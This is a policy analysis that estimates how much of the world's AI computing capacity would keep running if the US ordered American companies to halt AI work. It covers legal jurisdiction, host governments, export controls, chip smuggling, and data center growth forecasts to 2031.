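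American cloud companies are exempt from the rule's separate license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, but they would still need a license to serve a large Chinese customer there. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise it.

Congress is considering bills on the same subject. The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are hurrying to reserve capacity before new restrictions arrive. The much weaker Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

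#### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can remotely use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It combined guesses about known projects, including the Johor cluster and Alibaba's and Tencent's projects in Southeast Asia, with a multiplier for undiscovered capacity, and it calls the estimate the most uncertain part of its analysis. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

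The estimate covers American, European and Asian providers together, so it doesn't show how much a US order could reach. Megaspeed, for example, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Because Megaspeed is Singaporean, an order to US companies would not bind it. If the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites have the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

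ChinaTalk's figures set an upper limit on how much computing capacity Chinese companies could lose through an order to American operators. Including rented capacity, Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the world's AI compute. Of these, 1.8 million are in China and would keep running after such an order. The order would cut off 36 percent of what Chinese companies can use if American companies ran all the rented capacity, or 18 percent if they ran half of it.

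The rented chips may matter more for training than these percentages suggest, because many are newer than anything Chinese companies can buy legally. The data centers' distance from China is not a convincing reason for ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese developers can train large models on these chips. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, and the experts whom the Oxford team interviewed saw little difficulty in training at a distance. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article suggests that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

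If the November rule leads American cloud companies to drop their large Chinese customers by February 2027, a later order to halt will take less computing away from Chinese developers. Those developers may then turn to providers that are willing to ignore the rule. An order to US companies would not reach those providers either.

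## What an order to US companies would stop, and what it would leave running

Most of the world's AI compute, about 72 percent, is on American soil, where the US government can deal with operators directly. The capacity that US companies run abroad is harder to stop. In the central estimate, they run half of the 18 percent that is outside both the United States and China, or 9 percent of the world total. For an order to stop that 9 percent, five premises have to hold:

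1. US law can bind what an American company does in other countries.
2. The order covers the company's foreign subsidiaries and joint ventures.
3. The company can stop the work from a distance.
4. The host government lets it.
5. The work can't move to another operator.

If they all hold, about 19 percent of the world's AI compute keeps running. If the order had no effect outside the United States, 28 percent would keep running.

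These figures assume an order to every US company. The five hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so an order to only them would leave 29 percent running. That remainder includes roughly 10 percent of the world's compute that is in the United States, at companies such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, and the government could stop it with separate orders.

### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

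International law recognizes several grounds on which a state can claim authority, and Richardson and colleagues apply two of them to data centers. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its citizens and companies wherever they act. Google's data center at Waltham Cross is therefore under both British and American authority.

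Even when a state can make rules for conduct abroad, it can't enforce them there without the host country's consent. US marshals, for example, have no power to enter a building in Hertfordshire. But the United States can act against a US company at home, where a court can fine it or hold its executives in contempt. That is a strong threat to hyperscalers because nearly nine tenths of their AI chips are probably in the United States.

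The order would also need a basis in US law. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, and Congress has not written a statute for halting AI. The president could try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows him to block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The act fits an order to cut off a Chinese customer much better than an order to stop Google's own training runs. A new statute that expressly covered foreign data centers would remove most of the legal doubt.

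The US government has restricted what Americans do abroad before. In October 2022, the Commerce Department barred US citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and American suppliers began withdrawing staff from Chinese factories within days.

### What the CLOUD Act does and doesn't establish

The closest existing law on American cloud companies' foreign data centers is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. It arose from a 2013 warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the law at the time didn't cover data held abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to preserve and disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever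 it is stored.

Registering a data center in Ireland doesn't protect its contents from a US order if the parent company can retrieve them from the United States. A law on halting AI could apply the same test of control, requiring companies to stop any machines they can stop from the United States.

In other respects the CLOUD Act is a weak precedent. It requires providers to keep and hand over data, not to shut down computers or turn away customers. It also intrudes much less on the host country than a shutdown would. A provider can copy one suspect's emails without interrupting anyone's service, and the host government may never find out, whereas thousands of customers would notice within minutes if Microsoft shut down a cloud region.

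Congress expected that even demands for data could conflict with foreign law. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand if the customer is neither American nor living in the US, and if complying might break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the US. A halt would cause many more conflicts, with far more at stake in each.

### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

Under international law, a company generally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary is therefore legally Irish, even though an estimate based on headquarters counts it as American. The US government can still reach the subsidiary by ordering the American parent to use its control, or by writing rules that apply to the subsidiary directly. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran already apply directly to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

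Host countries have sometimes defeated such orders:

- In 1965, after the US Treasury told the truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China, a Paris court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract.
- In 1982, the French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries to deliver compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline despite US sanctions, and the subsidiary shipped them.

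In both cases, local staff could do the work without the parent company. A court-appointed administrator would find it much harder to run a cloud region, because cloud regions depend on software and engineers in the United States.

An American company that operates a joint venture's machines can stop them even if it owns few shares. A company that only holds shares has to rely on the venture's managers, who may not obey. The board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, dismissed its chief executive in 2020, but he kept control of the company for nearly two years.

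### Stopping the work from a distance

This premise has the fewest practical problems of the five. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to cut off whole accounts, and hyperscalers already manage their foreign regions through software they control centrally. An operator could first suspend accounts and end running jobs, then block access to stored models, and finally power down the machines. The early steps would take minutes or hours.

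Microsoft cut off individual customers abroad at least twice in 2025. In July, it suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned it, then restored them within days after Nayara sued in Delhi. In September, it disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit over reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. A halt would cut off many thousands of customers at once, which no hyperscaler has attempted.

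After a remote shutdown, the chips would still be in the building, and local engineers could disconnect the machines from the parent company's network, erase them and install other software. This is fairly routine with Nvidia's chips, since neoclouds around the world run them with software that anyone can get. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would probably be much harder to restart, because few engineers outside the two companies and their largest customers have run them at scale. The 133,000 TPUs at Waltham Cross are therefore more likely to stay off than a similar number of Nvidia chips.

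### What a host government could do

A host government that opposed the halt could ask a court for an injunction, order the local subsidiary to keep serving its customers, or take over the site. European governments have taken control of foreign-owned companies in recent years:

- In April 2022, Germany put its energy regulator in charge of Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian state gas company, to protect gas supplies.
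- In September 2025, the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, and Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary soon told its staff that they could refuse instructions from the Dutch head office.

The Nexperia case shows how badly a company can split when two governments give its staff opposite orders. Amazon's separate European cloud could split in the same way.

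The US government could act faster than host governments. A company can stop work within hours, while even an urgent court case usually takes days, and a takeover takes longer because the new managers have to get the machines running without the parent company. A halt abroad would therefore probably work well at first and become less complete over the following weeks or months. If host governments eventually restarted a third of the American-run capacity abroad, 22 percent of the world's AI compute would be running instead of 19 percent.

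Richardson and colleagues write that whether a legal claim becomes actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. In an allied country, the US government could prepare for a halt by getting the host to agree in advance not to interfere. Without such an agreement, it would have to rely on the host to tolerate a sudden loss of service that the host's courts could challenge.

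### Moving the work to another operator

Developers can change providers quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic signed large expansion deals with Amazon and Google in April 2026 and added CoreWeave as a supplier that month. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

A developer with a day's warning could easily copy its models and code to another company's machines before the order took effect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

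Finding enough chips to run them on would be much harder. In the central case, an order to US companies would stop 81 percent of the world's AI compute and leave 19 percent running. Even if the remaining operators dropped all their current customers, they could take on less than a quarter of the work that had stopped. Capacity was already scarce, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

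But a halt might aim mainly to stop a few training runs by wealthy developers, who could outbid hospitals, banks and small companies for the remaining capacity. The US government could order OpenAI and Anthropic not to move their work because they are American companies, but it couldn't use nationality as grounds for giving a French or Chinese developer the same order. The premise that work can't move is therefore sound for most AI work but doubtful for large training runs by foreign developers.

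### The present size of the remainder

The remainder, the foreign capacity that US companies neither own nor operate, consists of China's 10 percent of world AI compute and the part of the other 18 percent that US companies don't run. If they run half of it, the remainder is

10 + (18 × 0.5) = 19 percent.

Converting this to H100-equivalents requires a world total. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point, if chips take three months to install.

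Two methods give a more recent total of about 32 million H100-equivalents running in September 2026. The first uses the September list of data centers, which had 13.9 million, an estimated 44 percent of the total. The second uses Epoch AI's estimate that quarterly chip sales grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, about 32 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the middle of 2026, and those chips would have been running by the end of September. The methods aren't fully independent, because the 44 percent also depends on sales estimates.

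| Share of the 18 percent that US companies run | Remainder, share of world AI compute | Remainder at end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Remainder in September 2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 19% | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 75% | 14.5% | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The estimates based on chip ownership put the American share of the 18 percent at about a third to 70 percent, so the remainder is more likely to be between 15 and 22 percent. The table assumes that each country and owner has the same share of running chips as of chips sold. If operators outside the United States take longer to install chips, the remainder was somewhat smaller on both dates.

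China accounts for more than half of the remainder in the central case and over two thirds in the last row. Even if US companies ran every AI chip outside the United States and China, an order to them would leave about a tenth of the world's AI compute running.

### Comparison with one developer's fleet

The remaining 19 percent is more capacity than leading developers each use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That was about 11 percent of the capacity then running. The table compares the five largest fleets among the leading developers with the remainder on the same date, which has a central estimate of 3.04 million H100-equivalents.

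| Developer | AI compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Remainder as a multiple of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.9 |

If US companies ran 25 to 75 percent of the 18 percent, the remainder was between 1.3 and 2.2 times the size of OpenAI's fleet. If chips take two quarters to install, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and the central estimate of the remainder falls from 1.7 to 1.3 times OpenAI's fleet. In all these cases, the remainder was larger than the fleet of any leading developer.

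OpenAI used only about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve its users. The capacity that an order to US companies would leave running was about three and a half times as large as the half used for research and training. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of December 2024, the month it released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. That is an eighth of the capacity the order would have left running a year later.

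OpenAI's fleet is growing faster than the world total. Some analysts expect it to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which could mean about 7 million H100-equivalents. The remainder would be almost the same size, at about 7.6 million, if its share stayed at 19 percent. That wouldn't make a halt more effective, because OpenAI's fleet would be idle and the remainder would still have more than twice the capacity it had a year earlier. The remainder's absolute size is therefore a better guide to what other developers could do than its size relative to OpenAI's fleet.

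### Many sites and many owners

Hundreds of companies and public bodies in many countries probably share the remainder, whereas OpenAI can decide what its whole fleet works on. Much of the remainder is also already used for other work, such as recommending videos, running factories or answering customers' questions. To match OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, one developer would have needed 29 percent of the remainder in September 2026. A tenth of the remainder, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents, would have given that developer about as much computing capacity as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

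The Chinese government is in the best position to gather so much capacity under one direction. If China still had 10 percent of the world's AI compute in September, it had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, and a project the size of OpenAI's old fleet would use more than half of them. The chips are also spread over many sites. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, which was the world's largest in August 2024. If Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as H100s, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in well under three months. Chinese developers could therefore train models at the scale of two years ago on a single campus, but they would have to link several campuses to train much larger ones.

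Outside China, the remainder was about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, and a fifth of that could be at the DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia. The owner and operator of the chips there are unknown. If they aren't American, a halt would leave running a site with a listed capacity of 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice that of the largest site in the world in June 2025. If a US company runs the chips, the remainder may have no frontier-scale site in operation. For a halt aimed at training, who owns and runs the chips at this campus may matter more than several percentage points of capacity at small sites.

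Splitting computing capacity among many sites hinders research less than it hinders a large training run. Epoch AI found that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs of its models. Experiments and finished models can run on much smaller clusters than a large training run needs. Developers outside American reach could therefore keep improving their methods during a halt, even if no site were large enough to train a leading model.

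The remaining capacity is large enough to matter if a halt has to last. In the first few months, scattered ownership and existing contracts would probably prevent any single developer from replacing what the US companies had stopped. After that, a determined government, especially China's, could redirect enough capacity to continue serious research and train models that would have led the field in 2024 or 2025.

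### Export controls as a second means

The US government can also restrict the sale of chips. Export controls apply to American products wherever they go, and to many chips made abroad with American technology. Washington can therefore block the sale of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, to a data center in Norway or Malaysia.

Almost all foreign sites outside China depend on chips designed by US companies. Huawei is the main alternative, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, falling to around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. A ban on chip sales would therefore stop most growth in the remaining capacity outside China and slow growth in China.

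A ban would not switch off chips already installed. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. AI chips generally last several years, so Epoch AI thinks many sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. The remainder would keep growing for a while, because by September 2026 companies had probably bought about 40 million H100-equivalents but installed only about 32 million. Installing the other 8 million would raise the remainder from 6.1 million to about 7.6 million.

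The date of a ban therefore matters a lot. A worldwide ban in September 2025, when total sales were about 16 million H100-equivalents, would have limited the remainder to about 3 million, plus whatever China made for itself or smuggled in. A year later, the limit was two and a half times as high.

Smuggling makes a ban less effective. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Depending on how new the chips are, that could be 1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 through 2025. But if the higher figure includes chips smuggled in 2026, it is about 3 to 5 percent of all AI compute sold by September, compared with about 3 percent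 for Epoch AI's estimate at the end of 2025. In that case, the share of the world's AI compute that an order would leave running would change very little.

A halt would create a new source of chips for smugglers. US companies' foreign data centers would hold idle hardware equivalent to about 2.9 million H100s, at a time when nobody could buy new chips legally. Inspectors would need to know if any of it moved. Tavenner describes location verification, a set of methods for checking where a chip is, as a way to detect smuggling. The same methods could show that an idle chip had gone missing, but they could not stop anyone from using it.

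Richardson and colleagues observe that orders to operators complement export controls, because operators can restrict machines that are already in place. The US government could also use chip sales to persuade other countries to join a halt, for example by supplying only those that shut down their own large training runs. That would be a weak incentive if the halt banned new AI data centers everywhere, because a country that joined would have no use for the chips.

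## How the remainder grows with construction to 2031

As long as chip sales continue, companies will keep building data centers abroad, and the amount of AI compute left running after an order to US companies to halt would grow each year. This remainder could still shrink as a share of the world total if US companies ran more of the new sites. An order would then stop a larger share of the world's AI work, but developers beyond American reach could still do more during a halt than before, because that depends on the remainder's absolute size.

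The world total is growing so fast that even a large change in the remainder's share has little effect on when it reaches a given size. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year and the remainder stayed at 19 percent, the central estimate for 2026, the remainder would equal the whole world's present capacity in about 18 months, when the world total had grown 5.3-fold. At 15 percent, it would take about 21 months.

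### The Europe 2031 forecast

*Europe 2031* forecasts that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Europe 2031* builds on that forecast but assumes slower growth because of bottlenecks in chip production. Annual growth in world capacity has slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and *Europe 2031* forecasts that it will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031.

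The main bottleneck is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 projects about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. Using half of that capacity for AI chips would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts. The forecast is therefore physically possible, but it leaves little room for shortages of other components, such as memory.

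The forecasters used several methods to estimate regional shares. For Europe, they added up existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts, which gave almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, or slightly over 5 percent of the world total. They assume 15 percent for China, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, and about 11 percent (41 gigawatts) for all other countries outside the United States. Very large projects in six of those countries, including the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, add up to almost 24 gigawatts. That leaves a little under 70 percent for the United States.

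The forecast has no breakdown by operator. If US companies run half of the capacity outside the United States and China, the remainder in 2031 is

15 + (16 × 0.5) = 23 percent,

or about 85 gigawatts. The table repeats the calculation for a quarter and three quarters. Its 2026 column assumes that China had 11 percent of the world's AI data center power and that countries other than the United States and China had 17 percent.

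| Share of capacity outside the US and China that US companies run | Remainder, start of 2026 (GW) | Remainder, 2031 (GW) | Remainder, 2031 (share of world) | Part outside China, 2031 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 100 | 27% | 44 |
| 50% | 6 | 85 | 23% | 30 |
| 75% | 5 | 70 | 19% | 15 |

If US companies ran half of this capacity in 2026 and three quarters by 2031, the remainder would fall slightly as a share of the world total, from 19.5 to 19 percent, but grow from 6 to 70 gigawatts.

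In the central case, the remainder in 2031 is nearly three times the world's capacity at the start of 2026. The part outside China, about 30 gigawatts, equals that world total on its own, and would do far more computing because its chips would be newer. Epoch AI's projection for Sines, where Nscale plans to install Nvidia's Rubin chips, implies about 2.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would provide about 69 million H100-equivalents, or 46 million if a third of the power went to cooling and other overhead. About 32 million were running worldwide in September 2026.

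### Testing the forecast

The forecast's current growth rate is consistent with Epoch AI's data. AI compute per watt at the largest sites has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with 2.2-fold growth in power, this gives about 3.1-fold growth in AI compute, close to the tripling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

The total for 2031 is much less certain. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. That figure is a minimum, but it is far below the forecast's path to 370 gigawatts in 2031. At 23 percent, the remainder would exceed 30 gigawatts if the world total passed 130. The remainder would therefore still exceed the world's capacity at the start of 2026 even if the forecast were almost three times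 too high.

#### The US share of new chips

The United States has slightly less than 70 percent of the world's capacity in the forecast for 2031, compared with 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026 in the Taiwanese news report. Part of the difference is because the forecast is in gigawatts, which raises China's share.

If the United States kept receiving 78 percent of new AI compute, it would have close to 78 percent of the total in 2031, because nobody has yet bought most of the chips that will be running then. If China had 10 percent and US companies ran half of the 12 percent elsewhere, the remainder would be 16 percent (China's 10 plus the other 6). At the forecast's total, that is about 60 gigawatts, twice what the world had at the start of 2026.

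#### China's share

China's 15 percent is probably the least reliable of the regional figures. If China's chips stayed as inefficient as they are now, 15 percent of the power would provide only about 7 percent of the AI compute, not counting smuggled chips.

China's own chip production is unlikely to raise its share quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Washington could raise China's share by allowing more exports. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). If China stayed at 11 percent of world power and US companies ran half of the 16 percent in other foreign countries, the remainder in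 2031 would be about 70 gigawatts instead of 85.

#### Planned clusters

Public lists of planned sites suggest a much larger foreign share. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up existing and planned clusters from an Epoch AI dataset, leaving out China's plans because too little is known about them. The next table converts its figures from calculations per second to millions of H100-equivalents.

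| End of year | United States | European Union | Other countries except China | Share outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 2027 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 15% |
| 2030 | 40.9 | 2.6 | 32.3 | 46% |

Europe 2031 forecasts that countries other than the US and China will have 19 percent of the capacity outside China. If they had 46 percent instead, as in the last row, and China still had 15 percent of the world total, the remainder would be about 35 percent, or 128 gigawatts.

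But the 46 percent is weak evidence. The foreign share hardly changes through 2027, the period for which plans are most likely to be firm. Two thirds of the 32.3 million in other countries first appear in 2030, the year the Federal Reserve also assigned to smaller planned clusters that had no date. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, and a few very large announced projects, such as the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, can dominate its later years.

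Many announced chips may never arrive. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, tracks about 2.1 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips. Companies had put 5 percent of them into operation, were installing 15 percent and had only announced the other 80 percent. The 5 percent figure is clearly too low, because it amounts to about 100,000 chips, roughly as many as OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, alone had in December 2025. Even so, most of the tracked chips had only been announced.

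Europe 2031's database has a similar short-term problem. It shows Europe with about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. That would be 3 percent of the world total if the total grows 2.2-fold during the year, to 66 gigawatts, but the forecast puts Europe at 5 percent now and 8 percent in 2028. The database may be missing capacity, or Europe may have to build several times as much within two years to reach the forecast share.

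### How long sites take to build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the costs and revenues of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. Each site belongs to a hyperscaler and operates for twelve years. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference. Speed matters more. For a US site worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

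The next table shows their estimates of the time from approval to first operation for five of the countries. The last column adds the model's twelve-month allowance for filling a site with chips.

| Country | Months to first operation | Latest approval date for a full site at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | March 2028 |
| United States | 24 | January 2028 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | March 2027 |
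| South Korea | 40 | September 2026 |
| Germany | 42 | July 2026 |

By these estimates, a typical German or South Korean site approved now would not be full by the start of 2031. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months, while the American company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The estimates also leave out early planning and land permits. But they suggest that new policies have only a year or two to affect who builds most of the sites that will be running in 2031. After that, a site's operator could change mainly through a sale or a new lease.

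In the model, the UAE ranks first and the United States second. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition to data centers could cause such a delay if it keeps growing. Legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centers.

If a hyperscaler moved a planned site from Texas to Finland for this reason, the American share of foreign capacity would rise. The remainder would stay the same size because a US company would still run the chips. But a halt would be harder to carry out, because it would now depend on Finland's cooperation.

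### What the Iran war did to Gulf projects

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's military also threatened Stargate UAE. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials, and some developers changed their rules on working in person.

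By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf also rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They note that many ordinary commercial policies would not cover a drone strike.

The 22-month construction time for the UAE is a prewar estimate. The paper also models a short and a long war. In the short war, projects take six months longer, construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10 percent, and owners pay 0.5 percent of the site's cost each year for war insurance. A UAE site is then worth 1.7 percent less than an American one, instead of 3.5 percent more. In the long war, the delay is a year, the same construction costs rise by 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent a year. The UAE then drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

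Both scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. If owners had to pay $5 million a year for every $100 million insured, fully insuring a 100-megawatt site that cost $3.8 billion would cost $190 million a year. The price may well have fallen since it peaked, or owners may insure only part of a site.

So far, the war seems to have changed Gulf plans more than it has stopped them. The UAE may spread out its campus, and HUMAIN has started building at Oxagon. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the attacks did not scare investors away. An Epoch AI newsletter concludes that even a long war would not greatly slow construction worldwide unless it escalated dramatically.

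A longer war could still change who runs the Gulf's data centers. A hyperscaler can build in Finland or India instead, but G42 and HUMAIN exist to develop AI in their own countries. If American companies built less in the Gulf while G42 and HUMAIN continued, the remainder would make up a larger share of the region's capacity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5 of the nearly 24 gigawatts of very large projects that Europe 2031 counts outside the United States, China and Europe.

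### US export rules

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of chips that foreign companies could run in most of the world. The rule divided countries into three tiers (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, 2025). The first tier contained the United States and 18 close allies. The third contained Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, which could buy almost no advanced chips. The second contained all other countries, including Malaysia, India and Singapore.

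In each second-tier country, buyers without special approval could together install about 49,900 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice as many if their government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per customer each year didn't count toward the quota. The basic quota is a third of the current frontier threshold.

Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a status that exempted them from the quota. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have put 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the country's basic quota. A local company could get separate approval for up to about 320,000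 in one country, but only in stages and probably only if its government had an agreement with the United States.

Patel and colleagues concluded that the rule strongly favored Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies. This would also have made a halt easier, because US companies would probably have run most of the large sites in second-tier countries.

#### The repeal and the gap that followed

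The Diffusion Rule never took effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). The Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, which gave foreign operators a reason to stay with American hardware. The department did not formally remove most of the rule until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

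In the meantime, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries still needed licenses. The department confirmed on May 31, 2026 that they did, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached these subsidiaries without licenses. Quartz (2026) traces that figure to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. Even 200,000 H100s would equal about 7 percent of the remainder outside China in September 2026.

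#### Terms since November 2026

The November rule exempts American companies from its new license requirements for five countries. In Malaysia, one of the five, the British neocloud Nscale or the Dutch neocloud Nebius would need a license to install advanced chips, but Microsoft would not. Under the Diffusion Rule, they could have applied for the same status as Microsoft. The new rule also does not limit how much of its capacity an American company can put in one country.

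The rule probably reduces demand for local operators as well. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Operators in Southeast Asia could therefore rent American chips to Chinese customers without a license, but now they often need one. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to weaken demand at existing and new data centers in the region, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported.

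Under a draft US rule, a project with more than 1,000 chips would probably need US approval before the buyer could apply for an export license, according to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai. The buyer would also have to disclose the data center's purpose. The rule could give Washington much better records of foreign sites than any public list provides.

#### The export program

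The US government also promotes American AI abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI). *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups, and that the groups will get government help marketing to foreign buyers but no guaranteed contracts. A second route into the program, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on November 30. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that selected groups also get priority when the government reviews their exports.

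The AI exports program could increase the remainder as easily as reduce it, depending on whether an American company or the foreign customer runs the machines. It may also have little effect. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

### Foreign rules and the position in late 2026

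Host governments can also influence who runs new sites by requiring a cloud company to work with a local partner or to keep certain data in the country. The proposed EU ownership rules would reserve some sensitive public work for European providers, and Malaysia said in November that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of advanced chips.

France could add more to the remainder than any other European country. Europe 2031 projects that it will have 37 percent of the continent's AI compute by 2031, or about 8 gigawatts. France and the UAE are planning a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion, with backing from the Emirati fund MGX. If non-American companies ran all of France's capacity, it would make up about a quarter of the remainder outside China in the central case.

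India's policy favors foreign operators instead. It offers them a twenty-year tax holiday if they serve customers around the world, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. American companies would probably benefit most, since they have announced very large investments in India.

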